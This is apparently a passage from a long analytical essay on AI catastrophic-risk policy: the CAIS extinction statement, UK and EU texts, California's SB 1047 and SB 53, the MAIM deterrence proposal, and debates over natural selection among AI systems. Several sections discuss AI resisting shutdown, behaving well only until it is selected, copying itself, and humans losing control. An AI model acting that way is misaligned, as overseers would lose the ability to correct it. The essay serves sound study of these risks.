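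Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, had read the same sentence to the European Parliament in September, in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She then proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which reviews climate science for governments. She also urged the Parliament to adopt the EU's AI Act quickly, but the Commission had proposed that law in 2021, so the statement can't have inspired it. A few sentences later she offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models. She used the phrase "race to the bottom" in a passage about trade and cheap Chinese electric cars, not AI.

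The statement suited speeches like these because it recommends no specific policy, so a leader could quote it in support of a research institute, a scientific panel or a law that was already under way. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced their four categories of risk, they reported that the UN secretary-general had also said the world "must take these warnings seriously".

### The British papers and the Bletchley declaration

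Before the summit, the British government published a three-part report, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Two of the parts are relevant to CAIS's argument, but neither is a statement of government policy.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 50 experts for the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Its references include both the extinction statement and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the paper with the four categories, but not Hendrycks's paper on natural selection. It cites the overview as one of three sources for how AI might cause a catastrophe, and condenses them into three pathways:

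- An AI system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- Intense competition gives one company such a lead that its model controls or underlies many vital systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- People give AI more control over critical systems until they depend on it irreversibly.

Competition here ends with one company's model in use everywhere, whereas Hendrycks's selection argument requires a varied population of AI systems that keep competing. The pathway about dependence is close to what he and his co-authors call enfeeblement, but the officials don't mention rivalry as the reason people would give up control.

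The officials were also far more cautious than CAIS about the size of the danger. They concluded only that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, by which they meant extinction or the collapse of society, and added that many experts thought it "highly unlikely". The annex reproduces a scale on which government analysts use that phrase for a probability of 10–20%, but the main text uses "very low likelihood", so the officials probably meant something much smaller.

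The UK Government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* contains a fuller argument about racing. A company that causes a disaster bears only part of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent one, as with carbon emissions. A developer that adopts strict safety standards alone may fall behind its rivals. The paper also describes people handing important decisions to AI under economic and geopolitical pressure. Taking those decisions back gets steadily harder, and society may drift in a harmful direction without any developer intending it.

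The officials took these ideas, which resemble CAIS's argument, from other people. Their sources on racing include *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. They cite two online essays on the gradual loss of control, *What Failure Looks Like* and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. They cite Hendrycks elsewhere, but for a 2021 paper on unsolved technical problems.

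The UK Government also overstates the extinction statement by citing it as evidence that many experts fear a permanent and catastrophic loss of control, when the signatories endorsed nothing so specific. Elsewhere, government officials describe the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits. CAIS has a different order of priorities.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covers intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", with the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". These correspond roughly to CAIS's categories of malicious use and rogue AIs. The declaration doesn't mention extinction or competition between companies or armies. The closest it comes is citing accelerating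 investment in AI as a reason to study the risks urgently. Governments in a race may not want to sign a description of it, though nothing in the declaration shows that anyone tried to include one.

The Bletchley Declaration's wording spread further than CAIS's. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, repeats the declaration's phrase about intentional misuse and unintended issues of control almost exactly. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. This is the closest any of these official texts comes to the selection argument, because selection requires copying. But the recital treats self-copying as a dangerous ability of a single model, while Hendrycks argues that AI systems can spread without it because people copy them.

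Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Unlike CAIS, neither the 2024 interim edition nor the 2026 edition treats racing as a separate kind of catastrophe.

In the British government, the idea of losing control of AI has outlasted the word "extinction". In October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, included autonomous systems that might "evade human oversight and control" among potential future threats, and said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype. The House of Lords Library, which recorded his remarks, traces such worries back to the early days of computer science, so McCallum may not have got the idea from CAIS.

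### California's SB 1047

CAIS was directly involved in writing legislation in California. Its lobbying organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The other two were Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that champions a bill and usually helps to draft it.

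The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive adaptations of them. In its final form it would have required developers to:

- protect a model against theft, and be able to shut it down, before training began;
- write and follow a safety plan, and publish a version of it;
- test the model, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
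- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours;
- allow employees to report dangers without punishment.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other similarly grave threats to public safety.

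These duties overlap with the stronger legal liability and pre-release audits that Hendrycks and colleagues at CAIS recommended in 2023. The harms covered by the bill come mostly from malicious use and rogue AIs, while its security and audit rules address careless organisations. The bill's findings described the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks, but nothing in the bill identified racing between companies as a danger or limited how fast they could build.

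The bill could still have weakened the corporate race, though it couldn't have bound a foreign army. Every large developer doing business in California would have faced the same rules, so a company that tested carefully would have had less reason to fear a rival that skipped the tests. The size of this effect would have depended on the penalties. For a violation that caused harm, the state could have fined a first offender up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing. A company that expected a month's lead to earn it $50 million might have risked such a fine, though it could also have had to pay damages.

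The bill would have done even less about natural selection, because it judged models one at a time and the selection argument is about which models spread. An AI agent could obey its owner, break no law and gradually replace an entire management team. If thousands of firms used copies of it and people forgot how to run those firms, humans would have moved towards the outcome Hendrycks fears without any single model causing "critical harm".

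OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all objected to the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Their most serious complaint was that it regulated a general technology instead of its uses. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that nobody could make a motor that was safe in every machine. The comparison works well for a model that only answers questions, but is weaker for one that can carry out a cyberattack itself, since the developer is often best placed to test what such a model can do.

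Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, feared liability for changes they couldn't prevent. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and pioneer of computer vision, thought the bill would harm universities and small developers for this reason. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules because differing state laws would drive companies away. In August, Wiener amended the bill to drop a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and to make those who spent heavily adapting a model responsible for their own versions.

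The dispute over the bill showed how little the extinction statement had committed its signatories to. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Sam Altman had also signed the statement, but his company opposed the bill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Elon Musk, whose company Hendrycks advised, supported it.

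Critics also accused Hendrycks of self-interest, because he had helped found Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and could have profited from a law requiring testing and audits. He gave up his stake in the summer of 2024, which removed the financial motive. The conflict of interest also had no bearing on whether audits were a good idea.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which might give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making important decisions or handling sensitive data. The bill would indeed not have covered a cheap model designed for making pathogens. But the $100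 million threshold was meant to spare start-ups, and without it the bill would have faced even more opposition from people who said it would crush small companies.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security again sponsored it, this time with the Secure AI Project instead of the CAIS Action Fund. It keeps the $10^{26}$ threshold, published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It drops the duty to build in a shutdown, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The largest developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

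SB 53 covers part of the rogue AI category because it includes models that evade their developer's control. Its effect on racing is probably smaller than SB 1047's would have been. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. But published safety plans let outsiders see when a company weakens its promises in order to keep up with competitors.

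| | Extinction warning | Racing | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Quoted | Not among the risks he listed | Not among the risks he listed |
| Von der Leyen's speech, September 2023 | Quoted | Only about trade | No |
| British annex on future risks, 2023 | Cited | Part of one pathway | No |
| British discussion paper, 2023 | Cited | Yes, from other authors | No |
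| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No, but "catastrophic" harm | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Not a category | A reason why risks are hard to manage | Not a category |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | No, but mass casualties | Only through common rules | No |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | No, but more than 50 casualties | Only through common rules | No |

### Superintelligence Strategy

State law can't do much about rivalry between the United States and China. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang address that rivalry in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They reject a voluntary halt because they think governments would not keep to it, and they reject an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first because they expect China would try to stop it. Their alternative has three parts.

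The most original part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is its account of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that sees a rival about to build superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival may use it to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of it, which could kill everyone. The threatened government therefore has a motive to sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If each side knows that the other would do this, neither gains by trying to build superintelligence first. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this situation already exists to some extent, and that governments should make it more stable by stating which projects they would attack and by building data centres away from cities.

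Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, protect the files that contain the most capable models, and require safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means a country should make its own chips and drones, in case war cuts off supplies from Taiwan, and use AI widely in its economy and armed forces.

The game between two armies in the chapter on racing can show what deterrence requires. Each country there had an expected cost of 0.25 if both held back and 0.10 if it alone went ahead, on a scale where extinction costs 1 and defeat 0.5. Now suppose that the rival discovers and sabotages a secret project with probability $q$, before it can do any harm. The cheat is then back at 0.25, plus whatever the sabotage costs it, $d$. Cheating doesn't pay if

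$$q \times d > (1 - q) \times 0.15$$

If sabotage only returns both sides to where they started, $d$ is zero and a country loses nothing by trying. If the country also loses data centres worth 0.05 on this scale, the rival's sabotage must succeed more than 75% of the time to deter it. If the loss is 0.15, that threshold falls to 50%.

The threat of sabotage must also be believable. A country that discovers the project could join the race instead, in which case it would lose 0.39 in the game. It will prefer sabotage only if its loss from the added danger of war is less than 0.14, a little over a quarter of its loss from defeat. Covert interference with a training run may well meet this condition, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres may not.

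Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM's comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear weapons deter an attack because the victim can retaliate. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about how close its rival is to a breakthrough. A missile launch is hard to miss, but nobody knows what the last month before superintelligence would look like. A country that expected sabotage might also hide, disperse or bury its computers, which would weaken deterrence just as the race became more dangerous.

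Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear red lines, and that governments can watch for the point at which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. AI companies are also poor at keeping secrets from foreign spies, so a large project would be hard to conceal. These are reasonable answers to the charge that MAIM is impossible, but they do less to show that it is safe. A government whose spies can see that a rival has automated most of its research still has to judge whether to act now or wait, and a mistake either way could be disastrous. Their strongest point is that an unrestrained race has the same uncertainties and nothing to slow it down.

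The 2025 strategy departs only partly from what the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was saying in 2023. In its press release for the extinction statement, CAIS called for "global action" and recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, later wanted international coordination. Two months earlier, Hendrycks had hoped to "extinguish competitive pressures". The 2025 strategy takes those pressures as given and is meant to make them less lethal. But CAIS had held up the world's success with nuclear weapons as a model, and that success owed something to deterrence as well as to treaties. The overview had also already suggested tracking chips. Washington and Beijing could still cooperate on keeping AI away from terrorists without trusting each other about anything else.

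The strategy fits the selection argument much less well. MAIM would stop a sudden attempt to build superintelligence, but the advice on competitiveness would have countries use AI as widely as they can in the meantime. Hendrycks himself argues that this kind of competitive pressure leads armies and companies to hand over one decision after another to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that control could erode this way. But a government that followed its advice could avoid a superintelligence race with China and still end up with institutions that only AI could run.

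By 2026 CAIS was again considering rules for developers, and suggested that regulation may have to cover the development process. This is closer to SB 1047, which included duties before training, than to SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. The Action Fund still promoted American leadership in AI, so CAIS and its lobbyists supported both domestic restraint and competition with other countries.

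### Money and influence

Critics say that a few rich donors bought AI safety groups far more influence than their arguments deserved. Brendan Bordelon made this case in Politico in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He reported that Open Philanthropy, CAIS's largest known funder, had financed a programme that placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The concern is fair, because a congressman who hears the same warning from a think tank, a professor and his own adviser may think they reached it independently even if one foundation funded all three.

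The evidence about CAIS is more limited. Its documented influence includes quotations by Sunak and von der Leyen, citations in the British papers, and the sponsorship of SB 1047. In September 2023, the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, also named CAIS as a partner organisation. These are real achievements for a group barely a year old when it published the statement.

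Similar wording is much weaker evidence. Officials who wrote about a "race to the bottom" cited older sources. In its annex, the UK Government thanked experts including Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who had both signed the statement, but nobody from CAIS. Hassabis ran an AI company and hardly needed CAIS's help to get a hearing from the government. Showing that CAIS changed a policy would require drafts, minutes or testimony in which officials did something they wouldn't have done without CAIS. SB 1047 comes closest, because its sponsors worked on the text, but it never became law.

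The Action Fund had far less money than its opponents over SB 1047, which included some of the richest companies in the world. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. CAIS had more influence than its budget would suggest, but mostly over what leaders were willing to say in public and much less over what they required companies to do.

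## The view that human choice will keep AI tame

Governments mostly ignored Hendrycks's claim about natural selection, but philosophers, biologists and an economist have replied to it. Their main objection is that people decide which AI systems to build, buy and keep. If so, AI will evolve as dogs did under human breeders, and may become tamer.

Some AI researchers see even less to worry about. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the extinction statement, argues that AI has no survival instinct because it never evolved. Animals have one because their ancestors that tried to stay alive left more offspring. An AI system has no such ancestors, so LeCun says "intelligence and survival are decoupled" (quoted by the philosopher Maarten Boudry in *The Selfish Machine*, 2025). Chess programs fit this view because they now play far better than any human but are no harder to switch off.

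LeCun's argument is about where AI came from, whereas Hendrycks's is about what happens once AI agents compete. An AI with no survival instinct today could have successors that act as if they had one. AI also has an indirect link to evolution, because language models learn from the writing of people, who did evolve. And an AI might protect itself without any instinct, because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.

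### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry's essay summarises *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a longer paper on the same question that he wrote with Simon Friederich. The two philosophers accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, retention and differences in fitness. They also agree that AIs would probably become dangerous if they competed for survival outside human control. But they deny that market competition has the same effect.

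Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith that treats natural selection as a matter of degree. AI developers borrow from their rivals as well as from their own earlier models, whereas animals inherit their genes from one or two parents. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch and partly predict the result, while genes mostly change in small, random steps. Above all, people decide which AI systems go on sale, while wild animals breed without anyone selecting them.

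Borrowing between companies doesn't obviously make AI safer. Bacteria also swap genes, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly. Similarly, a dishonest sales technique that worked for one company's AI could soon turn up in its rivals' products. So the case for optimism depends mainly on who does the selecting.

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild. Developers also select against bad behaviour, much as breeders avoid breeding dogs that bite. When a chatbot encourages suicide or tells a journalist to leave their spouse,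 the company hurries to change it.

A domesticated animal can still be dangerous. Some breeders bred dogs for fighting and produced pit bulls, and an army that selects AI for killing will get AI that is good at killing. Boudry points out that even an army wants weapons that obey it, and that Russia and China would gain nothing from an AI that pursued its own aims. But fear of defeat could lead governments to risk building an AI that disobeys them.

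Boudry and Friederich also object to Hendrycks's use of the word "selfish". In the technical sense, a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish, because they spread by making puppies so appealing that people breed more of them. This doesn't make spaniels dangerous, and an AI system that spreads because people like it could be just as harmless. The objection is strong against the idea that power-hungry AIs will seize control. It is weaker against Hendrycks's worry about a gradual loss of control, because he also counts an AI that leaves people jobless as selfish, and such an AI could fully obey the company that bought it.

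Breeding might also fail if the animal understood it. Dogs don't know why breeders prefer gentle puppies, but an advanced AI might know how its developers choose between systems, and behave well only until they had chosen it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish before it had any reason to pretend, so pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers managing to stop it.

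This is a fair reply, but a few AI systems could start out slightly selfish because of a fault in training, and tests would mostly remove the ones that hid it badly. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that deception currently lowers an AI's fitness because companies retrain models that show signs of it, but this is true only of deception the companies notice.

### Markets that reward safety

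Competition can make products safer if customers care about safety. Boudry and Friederich cite airlines, which compete partly on their safety records. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too, although early critics expected companies to cut corners in the rush to build cheap reactors.

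These examples are less reassuring than they look. Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because they are on the plane, but someone who buys an AI agent may never meet the people it harms. Boudry himself attributes nuclear power's safety mainly to the public's fear of radiation, and he complains that regulation has made reactors excessively safe. Competition alone might have had a different effect.

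Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is also less well understood than these technologies. Engineers know the main ways in which a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and regulators can write rules about them. General-purpose AI could fail in countless ways, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. The philosophers reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Their ignorance led to occasional accidents, such as new varieties of potato that turned out to be poisonous, but not to a steady trend towards selfishness. This answers Hendrycks's argument but doesn't show that AI is safe. An accident with AI could affect many more people than a poisonous potato, because a company could put a faulty system into millions of offices before anyone found the fault.

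The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also optimistic about markets. They argue that liability, customers and slow adoption favor AI systems that are reliable and easy to control. A hospital, for example, has reason to avoid software that sometimes invents a dose, since patients could sue and doctors would stop using it. If hospitals adopt AI slowly, later adopters can learn from the first ones' mistakes. But a bank or an army can safely wait only if its rivals don't gain much by going first.

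How well liability works depends on how much of the damage an AI's owner has to pay for. Suppose a firm can make an extra €10,000 a year by using an AI agent with loose side-constraints, but the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost the firm €500,000 and other people €1.5 million. The firm's expected loss is €5,000 a year, so it gains by using the agent, even though the total expected loss is €20,000 a year.

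If the courts made the firm pay the full €2 million, it would do better with a strict agent. But if the firm is worth only €800,000, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most €8,000 and the loose agent is still more profitable. So even when people make every choice, a market with liability laws can favour strict agents in large firms and loose ones in small firms.

### How AI could go feral

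Boudry and Friederich think that selfish AI could still evolve if people lost control of its reproduction. Farm animals that escape and breed by themselves become feral. In the same way, AI would become feral if it copied itself without supervision, as computer viruses do, and natural selection could begin if the copies varied. Someone might release such systems by accident. A reckless government might breed them on purpose, as in a story by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of the factory that makes more of them.

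The philosophers Boudry and Friederich don't expect self-improving AI systems to evolve blindly, because such systems would plan their own development. But breeding produces tame dogs because the breeders are humans who want tame dogs. AI systems could choose their own successors with great foresight and still give no weight to what humans want. The philosophers agree that we should take such scenarios seriously, and deny only that natural selection would cause them.

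The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels think feral AI is closer than this suggests. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that AI is moving towards an ecosystem. Anyone can copy and alter an open model, so no single breeder is in charge. The original developer may select for docility, while people who adapt the model may select for versions that keep users hooked or get past filters.

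Boudry replies that domestication has rarely had a single breeder. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan. He adds that people want many different things from AI, so they are less likely to all end up with the same selfish type. He accepts that some people will breed harmful systems, just as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but he blames human greed rather than blind evolution. The distinction matters for Hendrycks's theory, but the systems would do as much harm either way.

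In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For instance, an agent that does something disastrous once in a million tasks has a 99.9% chance of passing a 1,000-task test without incident. If customers then gave it 10 million tasks a day, it would cause about ten disasters a day.

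Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They concede that evolution didn't cause this, but self-copying could end human control over how AI systems reproduce.

Boudry expects a stalemate rather than a catastrophe even if some AI systems went feral. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that prehistoric humans wiped out several species of large animals, but says that those animals could not match human intelligence, whereas feral AIs would face tame AIs working for us. Our safety would then depend on the defending AIs staying tame, which is the point in dispute.

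It may also be hard to tell when people have stopped selectively breeding AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when an AI system can evolve enough to need special controls. A company might formally approve each new version of its AI agents but in practice accept whatever version the agents recommended. The company would then have little control over which traits were passed on.

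### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that Hendrycks should have put human choice into a formal model. He makes this complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a blog post that puts Hendrycks's own estimate of the probability of doom above 80%. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, so Cowen couldn't see why someone with such an alarming view would rely on verbal arguments. He suggested two ingredients:

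1. At least in the early days of AI, humans "will reproduce and recommend those AIs that please them". So for a while, AIs will evolve to please us.
2. Humans can apply principal-agent contracts to AIs, again at least for some while into the evolutionary process.

As evidence for the first ingredient, Cowen notes that people already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He isn't sure where this will lead and accepts that some people may want ruthless AIs, but he doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires a research assistant. But an AI can please its user by flattering them or by treating someone else badly on their behalf. A model would therefore need to separate being pleasant from being controllable.

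A principal-agent contract is a way of getting someone to work in your interests when you can't watch everything they do. Suppose a shop's owner lets a manager keep all the profits, and the manager pays the owner a fixed fee. The manager then has a strong incentive to run the shop well. If the manager is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average income, this can work as well as if the owner could supervise everything. A risk-averse manager will want a steadier income, which weakens the incentive to work hard.

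Cowen applies the same reasoning to AI. With risk-neutral AIs, humans might get the best possible result. Risk-averse AIs would shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work in many cases, and if they shirked altogether, we might stop investing in them. He doesn't explain how we would pay an AI. Money, computing power and freedom might work as rewards, but they would also give the AI more of the influence that Hendrycks worries about. A contract also protects the employer only while the employer can enforce it or do without the worker.

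### Evolution in a simulated market

Economic models of AI races, such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describe how fast rival firms advance but not which AI systems spread. A recent experiment comes closer to what Cowen wanted, although it is a simulation rather than a set of equations. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created markets of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

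Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. They picked one of the five most profitable remaining agents at random and had Claude write a variation of its instructions for the new agent.

In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers carried no fine, but an agent paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, it produced, so it had to use 100 tokens or fewer per question to break even. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version with no payments and removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

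| Rule | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per question, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. This happened because Claude does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so the agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes. None of them did this on purpose. The researchers never told the agents how the market worked, and gave them no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds.

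The rise in accuracy under random removal was not statistically significant, but it may mean that Claude tends to make instructions more thorough when it rewrites them. In the Price equation, this would be a transmission effect rather than a selection effect. If the effect is real, the charge for tokens was strong enough to reverse it.

The market with fines gives Cowen's view some support, because agents there evolved to do what the customer wanted. But people also wrote the rules of the market that charged for tokens, and agents there evolved a trait that nobody had asked for. In real life, customers would soon abandon an arithmetic service that was right one time in ten, but they would find it harder to notice a similar decline in an AI that gave legal advice.

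Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that longer answers tend to be more accurate. Their experiment shows how rewarding one trait can change another. But a wrong sum isn't a selfish act, and the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding profit or speed would also make AI agents less honest or harder to correct.

### Hendrycks's reply on artificial selection

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding in the appendix to his 2023 paper, where he argues that people who choose AI systems often have much less freedom than they seem to. A manager may prefer a cautious AI agent but buy a ruthless one because the company would otherwise lose business. Her choice then reflects competition more than her own values. Hendrycks therefore finds little use in the distinction between artificial and natural selection, and holds that "nearly all industrial AI development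 is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction unimportant for biological theory.

Boudry and Friederich accept that the distinction makes no difference to whether Lewontin's conditions hold. But they think it makes all the difference to which traits evolve, and they accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". His argument needs the same meaning in both of its premises:

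| Meaning of "natural selection" | Does it shape AI development? | Does it tend to produce selfishness? |
|---|---|---|
| Any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including choices in a market | Yes | Only if the choosers reward it |
| Selection that nobody guides | Not much so far | Usually |

Counting every choice in a market as natural selection makes it easy to accept the premise that natural selection shapes AI, but selection in this broad sense has no general tendency to produce selfishness. It also covers breeders who compete to sell gentle puppies, airlines that compete on safety, and the simulated market that made agents more accurate. Hendrycks's examples of such a tendency include lions killing other males' cubs and cuckoos tricking other birds into raising their young, but no breeder selected those traits.

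The manager's dilemma is still real. Competition can force people to choose AI systems they dislike, but it can also force them to choose safer ones. If customers leave companies whose AI agents lie to them, even a dishonest manager will have to buy an honest agent. Because companies lose business when they ignore what the market rewards, competition could strengthen demand for safety as well as for ruthlessness.

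Hendrycks's better point is that people can choose freely between AI systems before they depend on them, but much less freely afterwards. Breeders control a species only while they can stop breeding from bad animals, and a company that relied on an AI agent to run its payroll might keep it even after discovering that it was dishonest. Hendrycks compares this to the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign to be more secure because too much relies on it.

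### What buyers, users and regulators reward

The dispute over breeding therefore leaves open the practical question of what the people who choose AI systems reward. They may not all want the same thing. Suppose a landlord buys an AI agent to deal with his tenants. He may want it to be completely honest with him but mislead tenants about their rights. The tenants also use the agent but have no say in which one he buys. A regulator could fine him for buying a dishonest agent, but only if someone discovered what it was telling the tenants.

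An agent like this would resemble a guard dog, which is gentle with its owner and fierce with strangers. It would be tame in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since the landlord could replace it whenever he liked. Whether such agents spread depends on how much landlords gain from using them, how often those landlords get caught, and how much they lose when they do.

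## Two other accounts of how humans lose control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a company with no rivals that chose its AI with great care could end up with a system nobody can control, because developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their co-authors worry that people could lose control of society even if AI systems obey their owners. Neither account requires natural selection among AI systems.

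### Training that produces the wrong goals

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. The book is just as bleak. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes its central claim as being that if AI companies build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, life on Earth will end.

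MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that quotes CAIS's extinction statement in its opening lines, gives the reasoning:

1. AI won't stop at human ability. In the game of Go, AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.
2. An AI that can complete long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its goal when something gets in the way.
3. Developers can't reliably choose what that goal is.
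4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an AI that stays switched on, keeps the same goal and controls more resources.
5. An AI far more capable than humans would get its way, so its developers would have no chance to learn from their mistake.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Developers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into code, and they can't read the result to find out what the AI is aiming at. MIRI distinguishes between *outer alignment*, choosing the right goal for an AI, and *inner alignment*, getting any chosen goal into the AI. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem.

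Suppose a company trains an AI to satisfy its customers and measures satisfaction by their ratings. The AI might learn to aim for satisfied customers, high ratings, or getting people to type friendly words. A weak AI would be polite and helpful in all three cases, so the company couldn't tell which goal it had. A very powerful AI that aimed for friendly words might find easier ways to get them than helping anyone.

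MIRI's main evidence for this is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our brains based only on how well our ancestors reproduced, but we don't spend our lives trying to have as many descendants as possible. Our taste for sweet and fatty food was a good guide to nutrition until we invented junk food. Hendrycks argues that evolution acts on AI systems as they compete, whereas MIRI uses it as an analogy for training, and the analogy would hold even if one laboratory trained only one AI.

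MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, whom they quote in support, has estimated 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, more than 50%.

### Replies to Yudkowsky and Soares

One obvious reply is that natural selection never checked what our ancestors wanted, whereas AI developers can test for bad behaviour and train it out, as breeders did with dogs. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" covers, among other questions, why training wouldn't remove the wrong goals.

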